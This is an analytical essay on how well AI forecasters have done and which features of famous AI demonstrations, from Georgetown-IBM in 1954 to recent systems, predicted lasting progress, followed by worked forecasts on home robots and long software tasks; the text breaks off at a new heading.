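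Elon Musk has often predicted that AI milestones were about a year away. In 2019 he promised a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year, which didn't happen. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor judged this mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to grade. In 2025 he said that AI smarter than any person at anything would come that year or, if not, "next year for sure". With a few weeks of 2026 left, METR still finds tasks that people do better than AI.

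Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor called this false in the relevant sense, because the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of who does the work. AI does now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was closer on the direction than on the date. Anthropic has also said it expects "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance under a precise definition. Anthropic gains from high expectations, and Amodei offered no reference class for these dates.

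Taylor found that most of the listed forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI. That is partly a selection effect, since people who expect an ordinary year rarely announce it. Taylor's own entry underestimated AI, which solved simple word puzzles sooner than Taylor had expected.

One forecast on the list included a probability, so we can score it. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36. A year later, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

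| Forecast for each year | Score for 2025 | Score for 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the end of 2025 the 10% forecaster looked far wiser, but by the end of 2026 the 60% forecaster was ahead. Neither did better than a coin toss. Two questions are too few to show who has better judgment, but they show how easily a forecast that is a year early can be mistaken for hype.

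### Kokotajlo and AI 2027

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of the next five years. He extrapolated from models like GPT-3 and tried to make each year follow from the last. He foresaw popular chatbots, training runs costing $100 million, US controls on exports of AI chips, and models that reason step by step in text. He overestimated progress in some other areas and underestimated it in others, such as the strategy game Diplomacy. He expected AI to match experts at it in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. The story gives no probabilities, and people who retell it mostly mention what he got right. The record is still impressive, because his correct predictions were specific and few others were making them.

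His next scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 with several co-authors. It describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, and ends with systems far beyond human ability. The group's rough median for the coding milestone was 2028, a year later than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is the group's own assessment of the first nine months. It compares actual progress with the scenario on each numerical prediction, and finds that progress was at about 65% of the predicted speed.

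| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The benchmark score had been 72%, so it rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including that AI agents would be useful to programmers while personal assistants would struggle to find users. The group admits that some of these were easy because they described things that were already true in April 2025.

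AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) repeated the exercise in August 2026 and put the pace at 70–90%. Part of this rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the group's poor result on SWE-bench. The group also reported clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects under state direction, the companies' security was weaker than in the scenario, and survey results on how much the public cares about AI had barely changed.

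The grading is honest about failures. Its method is to write a detailed path, wait, measure how fast events follow it, and adjust the remaining dates. At 75% of the scenario's speed, they expect an "automated coder" in mid-2027, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The method assumes that the remaining events will happen in the same order, only later. But the steps graded so far are ordinary progress in products, sales and benchmark scores. The part in which AI research speeds itself up many times over has scarcely begun, so the 70–90% figure is little evidence about it.

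The group's members also moved their dates later during 2025, when several measures lagged. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone who was only promoting a conclusion would have had no reason to move the dates later.

Another forecast based on trends did less well when checked. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and four as open or too early to grade. It rates the prediction that open-source models would fade as clearly wrong.

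### Forecasters who were too slow

Enthusiasts have also underestimated progress. Taylor's list includes AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser's prediction that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's 50% measure, this had happened by March. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumed a doubling time of 170 days and expected a time horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028. METR's estimate for November 2026 was already one week, so at the recent pace two weeks would come in early 2027. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) records its author's change from expecting progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be a good deal faster.

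The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more publicly. In 2025 he doubted that AGI was close, mainly because language models do not learn on the job as a human employee does. His median estimate for when an AI could do his small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, was 2028. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

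Nobody can score the new forecast yet. It assumes that AI research is more like mathematics than bookkeeping. His tax test would be a good check on the difference between the two, because an AI that does taxes must write to people, wait for replies and notice what is missing.

### The pattern by kind of question

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a cleaner comparison because one person used the same method across different fields. In January, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and estimated that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier one by December and about a 20% chance for the harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how the forecasts stood on 13 August, which Cotra judged with help from two AI models.

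| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Research done, writing in doubt |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Rival a top player after 50 hours of a new card game | Not done |
| Making games | A passable two-hour story game | Probably done | A ten-hour game as good as the best | Not done |
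| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Organising | A children's party for 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Far off |

AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's forecast, while progress in organising events and making video was roughly on schedule. Cotra thought that overall AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, but cautioned that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. According to Planned Obsolescence's review of 2025, Cotra's forecasts for that year had been somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on revenue.

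The individual records fit this division better than a split between sceptics and enthusiasts. On tests with clear answers, people who said that AI would stall, such as Caplan and Zitron, did badly, and those who extended recent trends did better, though both sides made errors. On machines that must work in homes and on streets, Brooks's cautious forecasts were much closer than Musk's, although Waymo came sooner than Brooks predicted. On revenue, the sceptics were wrong, and *AI 2027* did better than the many forecasters who expected less. Enthusiasts who set short deadlines for AI that exceeds people at everything have been wrong every time a date has passed, as Marcus expected.

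No one has a track record on the largest question, how far AI will change the world over decades. Caplan has a bet on that as well, with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet is therefore worthwhile for Karnofsky if his chance of winning is better than one in six. He accepts that his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period of human history.

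## Which features of a demonstration went with lasting progress

Many of the forecasts above were reactions to a demonstration. GPT-4's exam result changed Caplan's mind about near-term progress, and recent advances in mathematics changed Patel's. If lasting progress usually followed demonstrations of a certain kind, people could use that pattern to judge the next one better, whatever they think of AI in general.

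Looking for such a pattern requires a list of demonstrations chosen without regard to how they turned out. The fifteen below all drew wide attention at the time.

| Demonstration | What the audience saw | Who chose the inputs | Help that was hidden or easy to miss | Could outsiders soon try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM, 1954 | A computer translated over 60 Russian sentences | Makers | Dictionary codes fitted to the sentences | No |
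| Perceptron, 1958 | A simulated network learned to sort marked cards | Makers | None known | No, but the method was public |
| SHRDLU, about 1970 | A program obeyed typed orders to move toy blocks on a screen | Maker | Its author had tuned it to the published dialogue | A few people |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | A chess computer beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | Opponent | Experts adjusted it between games, as the rules allowed | No |
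| Watson, 2011 | A computer beat two *Jeopardy!* champions | The quiz show | Clues arrived as text, with no picture or sound clues | No |
| ImageNet contest, 2012 | A neural network named objects in photographs with 15.3% errors; the next team had 26.2% | Organisers | Extra training pictures, which the team disclosed | Yes |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | A Go program beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Opponent | None known | No, but the method was public |
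| Google Duplex, 2018 | Recordings of a program booking a haircut and a table by phone | Makers | Google picked the recordings; number of failed calls unknown | In a few cities |
| GPT-3, 2020 | A language model wrote articles, translated and answered questions | Makers and outsiders | People shared their best samples | Yes, at first by invitation |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | A program predicted the shapes of proteins in a blind test | Organisers | Its team stepped in by hand on some proteins, and disclosed this | Yes, from 2021 |
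| Gemini video, 2023 | An AI seemed to chat about what it saw, live | Makers | Still pictures, typed prompts, shortened waits | Not in that form for about a year |
| Devin, 2024 | An AI "software engineer" seemed to finish a freelance job | Makers | It repaired faults in files it had written itself | By waiting list |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of six problems | Organisers | Computing power and number of attempts unknown | In a weaker version |
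| Riemann proof, 2026 | A proof that a computer can check | Nobody: the conjecture dates from 1859 | An expert's guidance, which he disclosed; failed attempts unknown | Anyone can check the proof |
| CRISPR-like enzyme, 2026 | Claude agents found an enzyme system in DNA databases | Makers | Disputed | Unknown |

Undisclosed help turned up mostly in demonstrations where the makers chose the inputs. Google's December 2023 video seemed to show its Gemini model talking with a person about a duck as it was being drawn. Google later confirmed that its staff had used still frames and typed prompts. The programmer Carl Brown examined Devin's freelance video and found that the customer had asked for something other than what Devin did. In the enzyme case, about 950 agents searched for 21 hours. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that the researcher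 Mario Rodríguez Mestre called the result essentially the same as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

| Demonstration | Five years later | December 2026 |
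|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM | Its makers had dropped the approach | Phones translate Russian, using methods that learn from examples |
| Perceptron | Only researchers used it | Its descendants underlie nearly every leading AI system |
| SHRDLU | No longer worked properly | Language models can hold most of its dialogue |
| Deep Blue | A program on a commercial computer drew a match with the world champion | Phones beat every human player; its special chips led nowhere |
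| Watson | IBM sold services under the name; a large hospital project had stopped | IBM has sold its health data business |
| ImageNet contest | Error rate under 3%; similar networks in many products | A standard method |
| AlphaGo | Free programs beat professionals; successors mastered chess, shogi and video games | Reinforcement learning helps train language models |
| Google Duplex | Booked tables for users in several countries | Current extent of use unknown |
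| GPT-3 | Hundreds of millions of people used its successors | Its successors are among the leading AI systems |
| AlphaFold 2 | A standard tool in biology | The same |
| Gemini video | Due in 2028 | Live video conversation is an ordinary product |
| Devin | Due in 2029 | On sale, among many coding agents |
| Olympiad gold | Due in 2030 | AI has solved the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad |
| Riemann proof | Due in 2031 | Outside checks have confirmed it |
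| CRISPR-like enzyme | Due in 2031 | Function still unknown in early October |

Machines now do nearly every task on the list for ordinary users, including the one in Google's edited video, so even a misleading demonstration can show a task that machines will later do. Users waited about a year for live video conversation and about half a century for translation. Some method usually succeeds given enough time, so it is a stricter test to ask whether the demonstrated method itself went on to do more than to ask whether the task was eventually done.

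### Translation by rule and translation by example

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English versions almost at once. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how the system worked. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown University, had written a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and a set of number codes. Six rules used the codes to choose between the equivalents and to set the word order.

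The stem *ugl-*, for instance, could mean "coal" or "angle". Its code triggered a rule that checked the next entry, which was the ending. After *-a* the program printed "angle", and after *-ya* it printed "coal". Another rule swapped two neighbouring words, which turned *gyeneral mayor* into "major general". No rule could move a word more than one place.

Garvin chose sentences to suit these rules. They contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no word for "the", so he included few sentences that needed one in English. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a handful of patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes". About twenty dealt with other subjects, and reporters preferred to quote those. Hutchins concludes that Garvin had written dictionary entries and codes specially for these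 twenty or so, so the approach could not have been extended to more sentences of that kind.

Newspapers reported a forecast by Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) gave his estimate that 100 rules might be enough for scientific and technical writing in general, and a newspaper reported that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words. That is 200 words per rule, while the demonstration had needed a rule for every 42. The estimate depended on each rule covering more words as the dictionary grew. But when rules compare neighbouring words, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. A dictionary of 250 entries has 62,500 possible pairs and one of 20,000 has 400 million, which gives 6,400 times as many chances for an unforeseen clash.

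Funding for a full project arrived in 1956. The Georgetown team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. The demonstration later hurt its successors, because in 1966 the official committee that judged machine translation a failure pointed out that the 1954 output had needed no editing, whereas the output of later Georgetown systems did. But the later systems had to translate texts that nobody had prepared for them. Winograd (1973) argued that the basic difficulty was meaning, and that a program that only rearranges words and grammatical structures cannot produce even moderately acceptable translations.

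In the late 1980s, IBM researchers had a computer estimate which English and French words correspond, using millions of sentence pairs from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Google opened a free translation service based on similar statistics in 2006 and began switching it to neural networks in 2016. Anyone could type in any sentence, and the developers could improve the system by adding paired texts instead of writing rules. The transformer also began as a translation system.

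The 1954 team's work did lead to a lasting product. Peter Toma, a programmer on the later Georgetown project, founded the company Systran, and the US Air Force began using its rule-based translator in 1970. Patiently written rules could produce rough translations that readers found useful, but this took 16 years rather than the predicted three to five.

### Watson's move into medicine, and AlphaFold

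Watson's makers could not fit their program to the questions, because the producers of *Jeopardy!* supplied clues that their writers had already prepared for ordinary contestants. For each clue, Watson searched a large store of text for candidate answers, scored each one in hundreds of ways, combined the scores into a confidence level, and buzzed if it was high enough. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 for the two human champions it played. Its most famous mistake was to answer "Toronto" in a category about US cities, but its confidence was low and it had bet only $947.

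IBM then used the Watson name for cancer care products. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson adviser for cancer doctors before stopping the project, and never used it on patients. Doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering hospital trained a second product, Watson for Oncology, largely on invented patients. In 2018 the health news outlet STAT published internal IBM documents that described some of its recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect".

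The quiz gave little indication of how difficult this step would be. A *Jeopardy!* clue is one clean sentence with one right answer, and thousands of old clues with known answers were available for training, whereas a patient's record contains abbreviations, gaps and contradictions. Good doctors may disagree about the treatment, and nobody learns for months whether it worked. The company also used its reputation from the quiz to sell what was largely new software.

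AlphaFold 2 faced a test much closer to the job. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP, an assessment of methods for predicting protein structure, have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams receive only the sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make up the protein, and submit a predicted shape. Assessors then lay the prediction over the measured shape and compute

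GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids placed within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, and so on for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A score around 90 is comparable to the accuracy of a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4. On the assessors' overall ranking it scored 244.0, and the next best group 90.8, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*. The same paper discloses that they entered as a "human" team, because people had intervened on some proteins. They later reached the same accuracy without intervening.

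A biologist who wants to know a protein's shape usually starts with the same information as a CASP team, so doing well in the contest was already close to being useful in practice. DeepMind released AlphaFold in July 2021, eight months after the result. Each prediction comes with a confidence score for every part of the protein, and laboratories can check the parts they care about. The program is less informative about proteins with no fixed shape.

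Outsiders set the tests for both Watson and AlphaFold, and audiences saw the failures as well as the successes. This showed that each system could do what it appeared to do, but it did not show IBM's customers how similar answering quiz questions was to clinical work.

### SHRDLU and GPT-3

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed orders and questions in English, and the program moved simulated blocks, boxes and pyramids on a screen. It translated each phrase into a small procedure. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid" it looked for a block, checked that it was red and had equal sides, then looked for a pyramid and checked that the block supported it. If any check failed, it went back and tried another block. It also recorded the goals behind its actions, so when a user asked why it had moved something, it could name the goal the move served, and further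 "why" questions led back to the user's original request.

In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, Winograd (1991) recalled that he had "very carefully worked through, line by line", the published dialogue that made SHRDLU famous. He said a similar question would probably have worked too, but the pressure was to produce something to demonstrate, and nobody had tried to make a program that a stranger could use.

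People who used SHRDLU disagree about how well it worked. In *SHRDLU resurrection* (2002), a web page that collects their memories, Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student, recalls that the original never broke and that MIT sent out a couple of dozen copies. Henry Baker saw it crash "a lot". By 1974 Vaughan Pratt could not get a sensible response from it. Winograd had made some late repairs directly in the machine code and never copied them into the source code, and MIT kept changing the operating system it ran on.

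GPT-3 was much less consistent than SHRDLU, which would have been better at reasoning about which block sits on which. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word in a large collection of text, mostly from the web. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it without further training by putting a few examples of a task before a question. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but got three-digit sums right about 80% of the time and four-digit sums about 25% of the time. They acknowledged that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

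Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better on most tasks. Nobody had written separate code for translation, arithmetic or answering questions, so OpenAI could improve all of these at once by training a larger model on more text. Extending Winograd's SHRDLU meant writing new procedures for every new subject and making them work with the old ones. In a 2004 exchange on the *SHRDLU resurrection* page, sixteen years before GPT-3 appeared, Winograd said that the science needed to reach the early ambitions might take decades.

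In December 2025, Hesse (*SHRDLU*, 2025) gave three of OpenAI's models the inputs from the classic SHRDLU dialogue. The models could move the blocks with the same commands as the original program.

| System | Score out of 41 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded demonstration | 40 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Surviving version of SHRDLU | 13 | About nothing | About nothing |
| GPT-5 nano | 13 | $0.16 | 24 minutes |
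| GPT-5.1 | 32 | $15.69 | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| GPT-5 Pro | 38 | $94.96 | 5 hours 26 minutes |

Hesse ran each model once and calls the scoring ad hoc, and the surviving SHRDLU is a student translation of an imperfect copy. The result is still remarkable because OpenAI built these models for general use. It also shows how inefficient a general method can be on a small problem. GPT-5 Pro took several minutes per request for a job that a program of about 500 kilobytes had handled on a 1960s computer.

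### Six features, one at a time

The table codes the ten older demonstrations, which can be scored after five years, on six features as they stood within about two years of the event. The feature about mistakes refers to the use people had in mind for the system, because mistakes during a demonstration rarely do much harm.

| Demonstration | Outsiders set the test | All trials reported | Outsiders got access | Method worked on unrelated tasks | Improved with data or computing | Mistakes cheap or checkable | Task worked for outsiders after 5 years | Method did much more after 5 years |
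|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perceptron | No | Unknown | Method only | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No | No |
| SHRDLU | No | No | Partly | No | No | No clear use | No | No |
| Deep Blue | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watson | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| ImageNet contest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
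| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Method only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google Duplex | No | No | Partly | No | Unknown | Partly | Partly | No |
| GPT-3 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within biology |

*Outsiders set the test.* The task worked for outsiders after five years in four of the five cases with an outside test and in none of the four without one. These counts leave out GPT-3, whose makers picked from tests that outsiders had written. Garvin fitted his system to the questions, which an outside test prevents. Watson is the exception among the five, and it shows the need to check whether the test resembles the job as well. Deep Blue and Watson both passed outside tests, but their methods led to little else. The self-driving cars in DARPA's 2007 contest also passed an outside test, but a public taxi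 service took another 13 years.

*All trials reported.* Reporting every trial splits the ten cases almost exactly as outside testing does, since a match or contest publishes every result. Devin and Duplex give better evidence of its separate value. Besides releasing videos, Cognition reported that its program Devin had fixed 13.9% of 570 real software faults. In early 2025 the research company Answer.AI tried the finished product on 20 tasks of its own and counted three successes (15%). The tasks were different, so the close match is partly luck, but Cognition's percentage was a far better guide than its videos. Google's recordings of Duplex gave no success rate. A year later, Google told *The New York Times* that a person began about a quarter of the calls and stepped in on about 15% of the rest. By those figures, the program completed about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85).

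*Outsiders got access.* Outsiders could use the ImageNet network, GPT-3 and AlphaFold, and all three lasted. Access speeds up useful work because people find applications that the makers had not considered. It also speeds up disappointment, as happened when Answer.AI tested Devin. The public could not use Deep Blue or the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, yet strong chess and Go programs were soon available to everyone because rivals knew how to build them. SHRDLU did not last, although outsiders had two dozen copies. Access may also be more a result of success than a cause, since companies are more willing to release a system that works.

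*The method worked on unrelated tasks.* Before the 2012 ImageNet contest, neural networks similar to the winning one had already improved speech recognition. Before AlphaGo, DeepMind had combined neural networks with reinforcement learning to play 49 Atari games. GPT-3 could do dozens of tasks when it was released. All three methods went on to do much more, while the methods behind Georgetown-IBM, SHRDLU, Deep Blue and Watson each stayed limited to one task. AlphaFold is the counterexample, since DeepMind designed it for a single problem and it still changed a whole science. Working on unrelated tasks is also nearly the same as the outcome it is meant to predict, so this feature is informative only if someone judges it at the time of the demonstration.

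*It improved with more data or computing power.* The ImageNet network, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and Deep Blue all had this feature, while Georgetown's rules and SHRDLU's procedures did not. Chess programs had been getting stronger for years as faster machines let them look further ahead, which made Deep Blue's win over the world champion fairly predictable. But the faster search improved only their chess. Improvement with computing power was a good sign of further progress on the same task, but it was a good sign of the method's wider usefulness only when the method was also general. *SHRDLU resurrection* suggests that hand-written software might be quite capable if someone built it on the scale of the brain. The nearest attempt is Cyc, a project that has collected hand-written common-sense rules since 1984, and its results have been modest compared with those of systems that learn.

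*Mistakes did little harm or were easy to check.* This feature best fits the five-year record of usefulness. A chess player loses nothing by trying a bad program, and a biologist can test a predicted protein. But someone who reads translated Russian without knowing the language cannot see the errors, and a mistake in cancer treatment can seriously harm the patient. Even strong systems have hidden faults. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the best Go programs in 14 of 15 games with a trick that another program had found. That fault did its users little harm, but the same kind of fault would be dangerous in a hospital.

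### What ten cases can support

The strongest of these patterns could be an accident. Suppose the four successes among the nine cases used for outside tests had been handed out at random. The chance that all four would land on the five demonstrations with outside tests is

(5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / (9 × 8 × 7 × 6) = 120 / 3,024,

or about 4%. That looks persuasive until we remember that the table allows twelve comparisons, of six features with two outcomes. If none of the features mattered and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look this good is up to 1 − 0.96¹², or 39%.

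The features also tend to occur together. The ImageNet network has all six, and Georgetown-IBM has none. The use of deep neural networks after 2010 explains the outcomes nearly as well as any single feature. All four demonstrations whose methods did much more within five years used them, and Duplex is the only demonstration that used them and did not lead much further. Perhaps the features matter less than the arrival in 2012 of one very productive method, which companies then demonstrated in several forms.

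Anyone who fills in such a table today knows how each story ended, and this hindsight is most likely to affect the column on mistakes. In 2011, a hospital manager could have marked Watson "yes" by arguing that doctors would check its advice. SHRDLU's entry for unrelated tasks is also doubtful, because the program combined a large English grammar with reasoning and a memory of the conversation, and few people in 1972 would have called that narrow. The online essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* explains that observers overestimated the program because people are used to language coming from other people, and SHRDLU's human turns of phrase made it natural to assume much more complexity than it had.

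A fairer test would give people who don't know the outcomes descriptions of old demonstrations, without names or dates, and ask them to record the features of each. It would also use a longer list, since this one leaves out the robot Shakey, which *Life* made famous in 1970, and Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that its promoters said had passed the Turing test in 2014. Both belong with the demonstrations whose makers or admirers controlled what the public saw. Adding them would make outside tests look more closely linked to lasting progress, but the choice of additions would again be open to argument.

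### Soon useful or eventually important

Outside testing and mistakes that could be checked were associated mainly with usefulness within five years. Deep Blue had both, and strong chess programs soon followed, although its method did not spread beyond chess. Generality and improvement with scale were more closely associated with long-run importance. Improvement with scale was not enough alone, since Deep Blue had it too, and generality was not necessary, since AlphaFold succeeded without it.

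The perceptron is an exception to the pattern, since it scored badly on almost every feature but became the most important entry on the list. Rosenblatt and the Navy chose the cards that reporters saw it sort in 1958. Rosenblatt then built the Mark I, which filled a room and had 400 light sensors and 512 adjustable connections, each a knob turned by a small motor. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which the machine labels the Beatle George Harrison a woman because of his hair. In the 1970s a visiting student found one of the laboratory's experimental perceptrons gathering dust in a barn.

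The publicity did not help the perceptron either. Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961) complained that the newspapers had covered the announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". One headline had promised a Frankenstein monster that thinks. Rosenblatt wrote that colleagues had also misunderstood the purpose of the project, which was to model the brain, not to invent a device for recognising patterns. Judging the perceptron as a product therefore meant using a standard its inventor had rejected.

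The perceptron had two promising features in an early form. It learned from examples, and the same learning procedure worked whatever the pictures showed. Rosenblatt proved that it would learn any way of sorting a set of pictures that its wiring allowed, after a finite number of corrections. But the wiring allowed too few ways of sorting, because only one layer of connections could change, and more examples could not fix that. Rosenblatt's book has a section on sending error corrections back through an earlier layer. However, his artificial neurons were either on or off, so a small change in a connection usually had no effect on the output and gave no hint about which way to adjust it. As a result, some of his corrections had to be random. The version that spread in the 1980s solved this problem by using neurons with graded outputs.

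The network that won the ImageNet contest had about 60 million connections, 117,000 times as many as the Mark I, and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. A forecaster who used the six features in 1958 would have correctly expected the perceptron to be of little use by 1963, but could not have seen from the demonstration that the method would become powerful at a size nobody could then build. Minsky had considered that possibility. He built a learning network with about 300 vacuum tubes in 1951 and then gave up on the approach. He later recalled deciding that either the idea was bad or it would take billions of neurons, and he couldn't afford to build that.

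## Two worked forecasts

A forecaster in 1958 had to choose comparisons for the perceptron without knowing which would fit, and forecasters of household robots and AI programmers now face the same problem. Here are two worked examples. The word "judgement" in brackets marks numbers and decisions that rest on opinion.

- *The home robot.* By the end of 2030, will a robot be on sale in the United States that does several household jobs in a home it has never seen, with no remote operator?
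- *The month-long task.* By the end of 2027, will a public AI model complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a month?

Both need more precise wording before anyone can score them. For the robot, "several" means at least three jobs, and "does" means outside reviewers see it finish four attempts in five (judgement). "No remote operator" means nobody at a distance steers the robot or tells it what to do next. For the software question, the measure is METR's 50% time horizon, and a working month is about 167 hours. METR counts only work that people could not easily split into independent parts, so a model that solves a thousand one-hour problems has not done a thousand-hour task.

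### Household robots in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, robots could fold laundry and perform acrobatics. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the bigger challenge was getting a robot to do even a simple task in a new setting, since every home is different.

The best-known product is NEO, a humanoid robot made by 1X. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried it in October 2025, an operator with a virtual-reality headset was controlling it from another room, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). 1X did label two scenes as autonomous, one of NEO getting the door and one of it putting away dishes. The company's website says that NEO works by itself by default and that owners can book a 1X expert to guide it through chores it doesn't know. A year later NEO was on sale for about $20,000, but an operator in a headset was still running it, according to Компьютерра's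 *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Its hands can sense touch and control their force, but it lacks reliable autonomy for everyday chores, as Vargas explains in *Home robots can already walk* (2026).

A rival company, Figure, claims full autonomy. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company released a four-minute film of a robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher in 61 separate actions without human help. The film does not show how often the robot succeeds. If it got each action right 95% of the time, it would finish all 61 in only 4% of runs (0.95⁶¹), so one perfect take is weak evidence of reliability.

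Figure's next test was much more informative because the company counted the failures. In September it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered, and gave the robots three chores: tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. Under the rules reported in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, there was no partial credit. To pass the tidying test, for example, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. An attempt also failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Without prior training on a large collection of recorded human behaviour, the same hardware had a 9% success rate.

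Figure had taught the robot these three chores in other places, so the trial tested new homes and objects but not new chores. Figure also designed and scored the test itself. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that competitors say the model does not really generalise. But the company published a failure rate of 44%, which a promotional film would not include.

University researchers have taken a different route. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid and gave it a memory of the room and a set of ready-made skills, such as picking things up and opening drawers. The robot tidied a kitchen it had not seen before, with no training for that room.

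Brooks set his dates in 2018 for an easier goal, a robot that can navigate almost any US home, including its clutter and steps. He predicted no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. In summer 2026 he had seen no such demonstration and thought the product dates might be too early. He dismissed the films as "humanoid theater", set in mock homes with wide, clear walkways and no people. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he also expects robots' usable dexterity to remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036, and walking humanoids to remain unsafe near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems.

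### Three classes for the home robot

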